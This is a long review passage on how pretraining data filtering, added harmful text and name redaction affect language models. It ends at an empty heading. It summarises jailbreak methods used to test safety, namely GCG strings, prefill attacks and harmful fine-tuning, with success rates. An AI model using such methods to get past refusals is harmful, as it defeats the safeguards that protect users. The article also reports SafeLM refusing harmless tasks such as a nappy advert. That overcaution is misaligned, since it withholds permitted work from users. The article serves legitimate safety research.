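Quality filtering improved question answering at every threshold, and the lightest filter helped most. Under that filter, scores rose by 6.4% on academic questions and 6.1% on biomedical ones, even though the classifier gives both kinds of writing low scores. Scores on questions about books fell by 2.2%, despite the classifier having been trained with books as examples of good text. The book score comes from a single dataset, NarrativeQA, so one bad result could be chance, but it fell at all four thresholds, and by 6.7% at the strictest.

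A study at Apple suggests an explanation. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined classifiers that learn to separate a small set of good text from ordinary web pages. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are its probabilities in the two collections. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio between them. Suppose that stories make up 20% of the good text and 10% of the web, a ratio of 2, while encyclopedia articles make up 5% of the good text and 0.5% of the web, a ratio of 10. A strict filter will keep the articles and drop the stories, even though the good text contains four times as many stories.

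The researchers found signs of this in trained models with 350 million parameters. With two of their reference sets, strict filtering improved accuracy on school science questions but left the model worse at predicting the reference text than a model trained on unfiltered data. When they divided one reference set into tenths by score, loss fell on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The same thing may have happened to fiction in Longpre and colleagues' experiments, though they used a different classifier and did not test for it.

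Simple quality rules can also discard specialised text, as Reflection AI found with mathematics and code. *CuraWeb* (2026) attributes similar losses to a common rule that removes pages with too few alphabetic characters. Still, in 2023, quality filtering improved results most on academic and biomedical questions. Those tests consisted largely of school and textbook questions, so they would probably not detect if a model lost knowledge of an obscure theorem or a rare disease.

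### Removing whole sources

Some developers avoid toxic text by leaving out the web or other unruly sources altogether. Longpre and colleagues tested the effect by removing one group of sources at a time from the Pile:

| Removed from the Pile | Data kept | Question answering | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 73% | −4.8 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Books | 93% | −2.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
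| OpenWebText2 | 93% | −1.4 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Biomedical papers | 85% | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Computer code and mathematics | 81% | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 98% | −0.3 | −0.4 | +4.2 |

Removing Common Crawl did the most damage, lowering performance on academic questions by 5.9%. Removing academic papers raised it by 2.2%. The researchers attribute this to a broad web crawl already covering most academic subjects. Biomedical papers were harder to replace, and performance on biomedical questions fell by 5.8% without them.

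Dropping sources is a poor way to reduce toxic output. Removing Common Crawl hurt question answering more than any toxicity filter on C4 did, yet it reduced toxic generation by only 2.1%. A classifier that removes toxic pages from a source preserves much more of its useful text.

The age of the data also matters. Longpre and colleagues built versions of C4 from web crawls ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, trained models on them, and tested the models on dated news, tweets and scientific papers. Each year between the pretraining data and the test data lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after fine-tuning on examples from the test period. In models with only 20 million parameters, the drop was 0.08 points. Fine-tuning can therefore fail to close a gap in the pretraining data, and experiments on very small models can miss the effect.

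### Less text or different text

The main difficulty in interpreting these results is that filtering reduces the amount of distinct text as well as changing its content. The researchers kept the number of training steps equal but did not replace the text they removed. They acknowledge that the smaller dataset might explain why toxicity filtering harmed question answering.

The reduction was probably too small to explain everything. C4 without its word-list filter has about 198 billion tokens by an earlier count, and each model trained on 185 billion. The unfiltered model made about one pass over its data, the model with the strictest toxicity filter about one and a half, and the model with the strictest quality filter about two. Repetition still does little harm at four passes, and all three models were well below that.

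Dataset size alone is also unlikely to explain the results, because four of the models kept similar shares of their data, between 73% and 76%. Relative to their baselines, question answering improved by 1.2% after quality filtering, but fell by 2.0% after toxicity filtering, by 3.1% after the removal of the best text and by 4.8% after the removal of Common Crawl. The first three results all come from C4, but the Common Crawl result comes from a different corpus and isn't strictly comparable.

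How much the problem matters therefore depends on the finding. It does not weaken the gains from quality filtering or from removing the least toxic text, because those models improved despite having less to learn from. If anything, the true gains are larger than those measured. But it leaves real doubt about how much of the 2.7% loss from strict toxicity filtering came from losing toxic text in particular. For Common Crawl, it is hard to separate the effect of quantity from that of variety, although removing the code and mathematics, 19% of the Pile, barely reduced performance.

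The missing comparison is a model trained after removing the same amount of randomly chosen, harmless text. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) made this comparison on a very small scale in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They trained models similar to BERT on about 100 million words of text in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences slightly worsened the models' grammar and basic world knowledge, and deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences worsened them equally. Only deleting the toxic or hateful sentences greatly reduced the models' preference for stereotypes.

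That suggests the models lost ability because they had less text, and changed in disposition because the toxicity was removed. But they trained on a corpus more than a thousand times smaller than C4, so each sentence counted for more, and the researchers did not test toxicity identification. The result supports the doubt about general question answering, but gives no reason to doubt that a model needs examples of abuse to recognise it well.

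Some of the differences between models may also be due to chance, since Longpre and colleagues could train each model only once. Their paper reports the results of the unfiltered C4 model twice, and the two sets of scores differ by up to 1.9 points on a single identification test. Averages vary less, but changes of a few tenths of a per cent mean little. The study also used Perspective both to filter the data and to grade the output, so the models may have become better at avoiding what Perspective flags than at avoiding abuse in general.

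Another limitation is that many of the question sets supply a passage to read, so they are a weak test of how many facts a model has memorised. The models answered all the questions after fine-tuning, and the researchers suspected but did not show that prompting the models instead would give similar results.

### Why larger models want looser filters

These models are small by current standards. Training each one took about $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, a common measure of compute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites an estimate of about $5 \times 10^{26}$ for frontier pretraining, roughly 300,000 times as much. Reflection AI's larger models did best with looser filters, and other studies have examined how the best filter changes with compute.

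*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), an early study, compared models that match images to captions. Some were trained on a full set of 128 million image-caption pairs, and others on only the 10% that a popular filter rated best. When training covered 128 million examples in total, counting repeats, the filtered model was 7.5 points more accurate across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered model was more accurate.

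By that point, the filtered model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, and the unfiltered model had seen each of its pairs three or four times. The researchers describe the effect with a number $b$ that measures how useful a set of examples is for learning. In their model, its value shrinks with every repetition:

$$b_{k+1} = b \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau},$$

where $k$ is the number of times the model has already seen an example and $\tau$ is the number of repetitions that halves its usefulness. Good examples start with a higher value, but a strict filter leaves so few of them that the model soon has to repeat them. After enough repetition, a mediocre new example teaches it more than a good old one.

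Language models show a similar trend, even without repetition. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained over 500 models on different selections. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at $10^{20}$ training operations, and keeping the top 30% worked best at $10^{23}$. Larger models can apparently use variety that smaller ones cannot.

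In the same study, models trained on pages resembling the standard benchmarks did best on those benchmarks but lost some broader ability. Models trained on pages resembling 39 other benchmarks remained competitive on the standard ones without specialising in them. A filter can therefore appear to improve a model when the developer measures only the abilities that the filter favours.

### The case for no filter

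Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University took this reasoning to its limit in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, published in 2026. They argue that with enough compute, the best filter is none at all. To test this, they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it:

| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
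| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They then trained models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters on each version and on the unfiltered pool, for many different lengths of time. They did not fix the number of training steps because they wanted the lowest loss achievable with each dataset, regardless of compute. They also tuned weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values and reduces the harm from repetition.

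With little compute, the unfiltered pool gave the worst results. The 15-million-parameter model never did as well on it as on the four looser filtered sets, even after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes over the pool. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the pool than on any of the five filtered sets, and larger models reached that point earlier. The largest model had the lowest loss overall, 3.37, when trained on the pool.

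This takes a long training run because the pool contains every page in the filtered sets and much more text. A single pass over it covers the RefinedWeb pages once, along with nearly seven times as much other text. A model trained only on the RefinedWeb pages for the same number of tokens sees each of them almost eight times, so it learns the clean text faster at first. Eventually it has little left to gain from those pages, while the model trained on the pool is still learning from the rest.

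The model also needs enough parameters to learn from poor text without displacing what it learned from good text. The researchers prove this for a very simple model. Suppose that the data come from several unrelated tasks whose inputs are easy to tell apart, and that together they contain $\rho$ patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_\rho$. A linear model with room for $r$ patterns can at best achieve an error, beyond unavoidable noise, of

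$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2.$$

If there are three patterns with strengths 3, 2 and 1, a model with room for two loses the weakest and has an excess error of 1. If the strongest pattern is junk, the small model learns it and loses a useful one. A model with room for all three has no excess error, whatever the junk contains. Real language models are far more complicated, and their good and bad data overlap, so the proof illustrates the idea but does not establish it for them.

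The researchers also added junk deliberately, in one test by shuffling the words in each of a set of extra web pages. Small models got worse, but at 330 million parameters, models trained on most of the mixtures containing shuffled pages eventually beat those trained on the original pool. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" and "capital" close together, so a large model can learn something from it. Documents made of random letters were less useful, but the harm they did also shrank as the models grew.

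### From 670 million tokens to the whole web

A larger unfiltered pool requires a larger model and more training to overtake RefinedWeb. Billion-parameter models trained on unfiltered data overtook those trained on RefinedWeb after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model could do so with the smallest pool but not with the largest.

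The researchers fitted curves to these crossing points, using models with up to 7 billion parameters, and extended them to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, all the text in Common Crawl before 2023. One version assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other four passes over the pool. Both predicted that the unfiltered crawl would beat RefinedWeb at around $10^{30}$ operations, which is about 2,000 times the figure they cite for frontier models and ten times a forecast for 2030.

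A standard approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Under the first assumption, $10^{30}$ operations would therefore train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for some 40 passes over the crawl. Under the second, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters. Neither model is likely to be trained soon. For now, the argument supports loosening filters as models grow, but gives developers little reason to abandon them.

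The prediction is also uncertain. The largest pool in the experiments was 24,000 times smaller than the full crawl. The curves fit the measured points very well, but a good fit over a short range may not hold over a much longer one. The full crawl contains many more duplicates than a small random sample, and recent crawls contain more AI-generated text. The researchers mention both problems but expect duplicates not to change the general conclusion.

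Small samples also make strict filters look worse than they might be in practice. DCLM-Baseline left only 14 million tokens, which is very little for a billion-parameter model. When the researchers raised this to 100 million, the unfiltered pool still did better with enough training. This partly answers the objection, though 100 million tokens is still a tiny dataset.

Strict filtering has so far worked better at larger scale. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb, a superset about ten times larger. The repeated, stricter dataset gave better average results on 22 tasks, with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. This depended on tuning the weight decay. In the largest model, doubling it raised the score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523.

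The two findings are compatible. Fang and colleagues fixed the amount of training on both datasets, while the Stanford researchers trained on each dataset for as long as it kept improving the model. Fang and colleagues also expect that when data are much scarcer than compute, many passes over the strictly filtered dataset would do worse than a few over the looser one. The two groups disagree mainly about emphasis, since Fang and colleagues argue that filtering will remain important however large models become.

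### What the argument leaves untested

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto measured loss on three collections of fairly clean English text: C4, a set of educational web pages and a set of machine-written lessons. Loss gives smooth results with small models, but a model with lower loss isn't always more useful. The strictly filtered models that Nait Saada and colleagues trained answered more questions correctly but predicted some reference text less well, so judging by loss alone could undervalue a filter. Mohri and colleagues also tried three question-answering benchmarks and saw roughly the same trends as for loss, but with much more noise.

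Their results are even less informative about harm filters, because three of the five filters have nothing to do with harmful content and the researchers did not measure toxic output. A model trained on the entire crawl might have the lowest loss and also produce the most abuse. The results from 2023 suggest that it would also be good at recognising abuse. These experiments cannot show whether the performance lost to a toxicity filter grows or shrinks with model size.

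Rare facts are another gap. In an appendix, the researchers offer a simple theory of when a filter helps with a factual question. Let $p$ be the share of relevant training text that supports the right answer. Let $t$ be the fraction of that correct text that the filter keeps and $f$ the fraction of the incorrect text that it keeps. The filter then lowers the model's loss on the answer by

$$-\ln\!\left(p + (1-p)\frac{f}{t}\right).$$

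If 90% of the relevant text is correct, a filter that keeps half of the correct text and a quarter of the incorrect text lowers the loss by about 0.05. A very strict filter that keeps 2% of the correct text and 4% of the incorrect text raises the loss by about 0.1. Filtering helps only if it keeps a larger share of the correct text than of the incorrect text, and the possible benefit is small when most of the text is already correct.

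The researchers searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. Most pages did neither, but supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least twelve to one. This suggests that removing false text is a weak reason to filter for quality. But neither this study nor the one from 2023 separately tested rarely mentioned facts, which a strict filter is most likely to erase. Neither measured calibration, so they cannot show whether a model that has lost facts also becomes less confident about them.

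### Filters and scaling curves

One large study does include a filter for offensive content. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 23 versions of Common Crawl. For each version, they fitted a curve that predicts loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

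$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

A larger $\alpha$ means loss falls faster as the model grows, and a larger $\beta$ means it falls faster with more data. Researchers had often assumed that cleaning the data changes only the data term. In one set of fits, removing offensive documents raised $\alpha$ from 0.26 to 0.44 and lowered $\beta$ from 0.23 to 0.18. Under those fits, a developer who filters out offensive text should train a smaller model on more tokens than one who leaves it in.

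The curves for different filters often crossed, so the best dataset for a small model was not always the best for a large one. The exact exponents may be unreliable, because $A$ tended to rise with $\alpha$, and $B$ with $\beta$ (correlations of around 0.9), which can happen when several combinations of values fit the same points almost equally well. The filters' rankings also agreed only moderately across different kinds of test text. Still, the crossings are a good reason not to assume that the 2.7% loss from strict toxicity filtering at 1.5 billion parameters would be the same in a model a hundred times larger.

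## Putting harmful text back: the 4chan and SafeLM experiments

In the ablations from 2023, models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising abuse but also produced more of it. But most people only use a model after post-training, so they are affected only by the harmful output that remains at that point. Two experiments from 2025 suggest that developers can control a model more easily if its pretraining data includes some harmful material. One added raw posts from an abusive forum, and the other added harmful pages that a model had rewritten with warnings and explanations.

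### How concepts become entangled

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by four researchers at Harvard, starts from a theory of how models store concepts. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts, or features, seem to correspond to directions in this space, so a point further along the "toxic" direction represents more toxic text. A model has more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. When developers push a model away from toxicity, they also shift any feature whose direction overlaps with the toxic one, which may damage unrelated abilities.

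The researchers call this overlap entanglement. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, written as a vector of length 1, then its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

the largest absolute cosine between that direction and any other. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 0. A feature that shares its direction with another scores 1, and so does one that points exactly the opposite way, because nobody can change one of the pair without changing the other.

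If three features in a plane have evenly spaced directions, they are 120° apart. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the directions are instead only 20° apart and the third is as close as possible to a right angle with both, the third feature's entanglement drops to 0.17, but that of the other two rises to 0.94. A model can therefore separate one concept clearly from the rest, but the directions of the other concepts must then be closer together.

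With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

or more. For three features in a plane, this gives 0.5, so even spacing is the best that a model can do for all three at once.

The researchers tested how the amount of data affects entanglement in a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, for which the formula gives 0.43. The features were short repeating sequences of symbols, and the researchers varied how often some of them appeared in training. Common features had an entanglement of about 0.8. Rare features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards the same level as they appeared more often. A language model trained on little abuse may likewise store toxicity in a direction that it also uses for something else. This is only a hypothesis, because in real language models the researchers measured how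 easily they could detect toxicity but not how entangled it was.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Olmo models with 1 billion parameters. The clean text was about 20 billion tokens of C4, which its developers had already filtered with a word list. The researchers added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models on each mixture. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so a loss of clean text can't explain the results. But the models with the most 4chan text also trained for longer, on 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion.

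The extra text had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52% for every mixture.

The researchers tested how well the models represented toxicity using probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from a model's internal numbers. They trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, to separate toxic from harmless statements in ToxiGen. The probes were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none (p = 0.0002). The 4chan model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes. The p-value comes from comparing heads within two models, so it is weak evidence that newly trained models would show the same difference.

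The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The main one was steering, which shifts the activity of 30 selected heads away from the toxic direction during text generation. They also tried prompting for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. The table compares the models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%. Perspective scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100, using prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text.

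| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, 0% | RTP, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
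| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after any of the treatments. Steering helped most when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. Above that share, toxicity after steering rose but stayed below the clean model's.

The steering results make the 4chan model's advantage look larger than it is, because the same strength of steering damaged that model more. Medium steering raised its loss by 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the clean model. A fairer comparison is at similar loss, between the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). The 4chan model's toxicity was then much lower on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly higher on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage on ToxiGen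 may be partly because the researchers trained their probes on that dataset.

DPO provides better evidence because it is a common post-training method, raised both models' loss by about the same amount, and left the 4chan model much less toxic than the other model on both sets of prompts. With supervised fine-tuning, the difference in toxicity was only about two points.

The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack worked on 80% of 200 requests for one model and 82% for the other. With strong steering, it worked on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could easily be due to chance.

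Another weakness is that 4chan differs from C4 in much more than toxicity, since its posts are short, informal and argumentative. The researchers didn't train a model with the same amount of text from a polite forum, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the abuse itself. 4chan is also far more extreme than most of what a web filter removes. The 10% figure applies to this source and these small models, and the researchers advise developers to find their own figure.

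### SafeLM rewrites harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept the subject matter of harmful pages but changed how the pages presented it. Their model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, mostly from educational web pages, with some code, mathematics and synthetic text. Two classifiers scored each page's risk from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team used the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible.

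For pages that scored 1 to 3, a Llama model wrote new versions that explained why the content was sensitive, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The team calls this recontextualisation. One page described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that it shows a painful part of history connected to racism. The opening printed in the paper leaves out the place, the year and the number of victims.

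The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. It then rewrote these conversations as moral lessons in the style of educational web pages.

Finally, the team inserted a warning tag at random points in risky passages, so that the model learned to associate the tag with harm. As the model writes, a procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations at each step, discards the half that the model is most likely to follow with the tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

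### How much came from filtering

In Maini and colleagues' main result, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with (the attack success rate) fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The team measured these rates after post-training the models and then fine-tuning them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All the models refused almost every harmful request before the fine-tuning, but even harmless training of this kind can weaken a model's refusals.

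The team added its changes one at a time. The table also shows average accuracy across nine benchmarks and separate accuracy for one of them, TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks | Benchmark average | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
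| + refusals | 25.1% | – | – |
| + moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| + warning tags | about 8% | – | – |

Filtering alone made the model comply with more harmful requests, and the whole reduction in compliance came from what the team added afterwards. Moral education brought the smallest gain in the team's results (5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting, 8.5 for refusals and about 12 for tags), although Maini and colleagues describe it as bringing the largest. The order of the additions may have affected these gains, since the team tested each one only on top of the earlier ones.

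When the team used the tags only in fine-tuning, the attack rate after the mathematics training was about 30%, almost four times as high as with tags in pretraining.

Maini and colleagues suggest that the filtered model never learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. That is plausible, although the model did see harmful requests and refusals in post-training. Some of the harm may have come from losing ordinary text, because the filter was unusually strict. It kept only pages with the lowest possible risk score, and the scoring method tended to mark safe pages as risky.

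A follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, supports part of the result. They trained similar models on safe pages and added the rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Before post-training, and with ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four, which confirms that the additions help. But the study included no model trained on unfiltered data, so the finding that strict filtering is worse than no filtering still rests on the original 5-point difference.

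Starting the interventions later sometimes worked better. With ordinary generation, the safest models before the mathematics training were those whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. Starting earlier also meant more synthetic text, which makes the effect of timing harder to isolate. But Sam and colleagues point out that more of this text did not consistently make a model safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation.

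*Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar pattern for text about AI systems, where adding good examples helped more than filtering out bad ones.

### Lost facts and unnecessary refusals

The results conflict on whether rewriting pages makes a model lose facts, as the Duluth example suggests it might. In the original SafeLM experiments, adding rewritten pages lowered the TriviaQA score from 34.6% to 33.0%. In the follow-up, the model trained with rewritten pages from the start scored 12.7%, while the model trained only on safe pages scored 6.0%. The two studies trained similar models but got very different scores, so their test settings probably differed. Neither study measured recall of rare facts separately.

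SafeLM's developers also give two accounts of over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. They mention a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction, but in their results section they report no apparent loss on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. In the follow-up, models whose interventions began earlier complied slightly more often with ordinary requests. With SafeBeam they refused slightly more often, though the answers they did give were more helpful.

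In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the released SafeLM and found a clearer problem. It scored 88.7% on a measure of helpfulness that penalises unnecessary refusals, compared with 93.7% for their own baseline model. It refused to write a Japanese travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style, partly because this would not be "culturally appropriate", and it refused to write an advertisement for nappies. It also followed detailed instructions only about half as often as the baseline. But SafeLM had different post-training and six times as much pretraining data, so this comparison cannot show that rewriting the pretraining data caused the refusals. In the follow-up, where the models were better matched, there was no such problem in ordinary generation.

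### Safety reflections as a third approach

Li and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, argue that neither filtering nor rewriting is enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. To test this, they built a small artificial world in which made-up drugs cause made-up health outcomes, some of them dangerous. A user may ask what a drug does, including its side effects, but a request for a drug that causes a dangerous outcome counts as harmful.

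They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on text about this world. One filter removed only sentences that named a dangerous outcome before its cause, such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B". The remaining text still included "drug B leads to heart failure", and the model learned from safe examples how to name the cause of an outcome, so it had everything it needed to answer the harmful question.

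All the models refused direct harmful requests after post-training, so the researchers used two attacks. In a prefill attack, they wrote the beginning of the model's answer to get past a refusal. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on harmless questions. The filtered model gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests under the first attack and 43.2% after the second. A model trained on sentences rewritten to describe the outcome as dangerous did worse, at 43.0% and 62.0%. A warning seems to help little if the sentence still contains the harmful fact.

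A stricter filter removed every sentence about a dangerous outcome. This brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of that drop was inevitable, because some permitted questions were about dangerous side effects and the filter had deleted the answers. The dilemma is real within the artificial world, but its designers built it in, so the experiment doesn't measure how often harmless facts add up to harmful knowledge on the actual web.

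Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words. A small classifier adds a label after each segment, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. A marker that ends the text follows each "Unsafe" label, so the model learns to stop there. Post-training uses the same format, so the model learns to classify text throughout its training and later classifies its own output in the same way. In the artificial world, this reduced the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, and the model answered 75.0% of permitted questions correctly.

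The researchers also trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, they added reflections to one, both or neither. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests under a prefill attack and under GCG attacks on two sets of requests.

| Reflections added to | Prefill | GCG, AdvBench | GCG, DirectHarm4 |
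|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Post-training accounted for most of the reduction in successful prefill attacks. Reflections in pretraining alone either didn't help or made things worse, but when post-training also included them, they roughly halved the number of prefill attacks that still succeeded. The model with reflections in both stages also recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% when reflections came only in post-training, though it raised slightly more false alarms.

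The protection is much weaker if someone else controls the model. In the main fine-tuning tests, the researchers mixed about 30 examples from the model's original post-training data into the attacker's data and changed the prompt format so that the model began with a reflection. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning raised the attack rate to only 7% with these measures, compared with 79.5% without them. A company can impose such measures if it offers fine-tuning on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model's weights.

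### What kind of harmful text helps

Reflections add judgments to the training text, but no extra harmful content. Together with SafeLM, this suggests that how harmful text appears may matter as much as whether it appears. An experiment on the end of pretraining also suggests this. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters on 500 million tokens from one of six sources. One source contained harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, followed by criticism or corrections. The others included ordinary web text, strictly filtered web text and general writing about values and how models should behave.

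After identical fine-tuning, the models refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then applied DPO with general preference data, which made all the models refuse less often. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the model that had finished on ordinary web text, but by only 24.0 in the one that had finished on criticised harmful text. Finishing on filtered web text or the writing about values gave little or no protection. The protection from criticised harmful text disappeared when Lu and colleagues put filtered web text after it. It also almost disappeared when the final stage was only a few hundredths of a per cent the size of the earlier training, so a developer of a much larger model would probably need far more than 500 million tokens.

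Examples in which a model simply complies with harmful requests appear to have the opposite effect. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compared Qwen models given only safety training with others first trained on harmful answers. Both kinds refused about equally often, but when researchers then trained them on harmful answers, the models with earlier harmful training started complying sooner. In *DATE-LM* (2025), adding a small proportion of unsafe examples to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its rate of unsafe responses on one test from 62% to 86%. This fits the Harvard result, in which the 4chan models were also more toxic before treatment.

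The 4chan posts had no criticism attached, yet DPO still worked better on the models trained on them, so commentary may not be essential to reduce insults. Most of the SafeLM and reflection tests, however, concern instructions for crime, which are a different problem. Technical knowledge differs from both. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that a model can learn to refuse medical questions just by telling unfamiliar words from familiar ones, whereas abuse mostly consists of words familiar to every model.

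The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and those in the first two experiments had fewer than 2 billion. Larger models may need less help from pretraining. Li and colleagues tested models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Among those trained on reflections only in post-training, the larger models were much better at recognising harm. They still did worse than models that had also been trained on reflections in pretraining, but the gap was smaller at larger sizes.

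## Language models trained on text without names

Harmful pages make up a small part of most training data, but names appear almost everywhere. Dropping every page that mentions a person would leave very little text, so developers who want to protect privacy usually redact names instead. Cohen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what happens when names are redacted throughout pretraining. Their own aim was a more reliable model, one that takes its facts from documents supplied with a question, because facts in a model's memory can be wrong or out of date.

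### One sentence through the pipeline

One of the researchers' examples contains the sentence "Leonardo DiCaprio was born in Los Angeles, California." Before training, a name detector (software that finds names and sorts them into types) marks the names of the actor and the place. It detects eleven types of name, including people, organisations, products and the titles of books and songs. Dates and numbers stay in place because the researchers thought a model might need them to follow the text.

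The software then changes the sentence to "PERSON442 was born in GPE861", where GPE stands for a country, state or city. Every "Leonardo DiCaprio" in that document becomes PERSON442, but the next document about the actor uses a different number. The model trains on the masked text as usual.

Suppose a user later asks where DiCaprio was born and supplies an article about the actor. The software masks the question and the article with the same placeholders. The model finds the sentence about PERSON442 and answers "GPE861", which the software changes back to "Los Angeles, California". Without the article, the model would receive only the unanswerable question "Where was PERSON442 born?"

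The detector's mistakes can also make a question unanswerable. In one example, it mistook "microwave" for a product name, so the question became whether a PRODUCT195 would heat a brick faster than a glass of water. The model correctly answered no, with 61% confidence, although the question no longer identified the product. In another, the model had to check a claim about the actor who played Jack in *Titanic*. The software left "Jack" in the claim but masked "Jack Dawson" in the evidence. The model correctly judged the claim true, although nothing in the masked evidence identified the character as Jack.

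### What the model lost and gained

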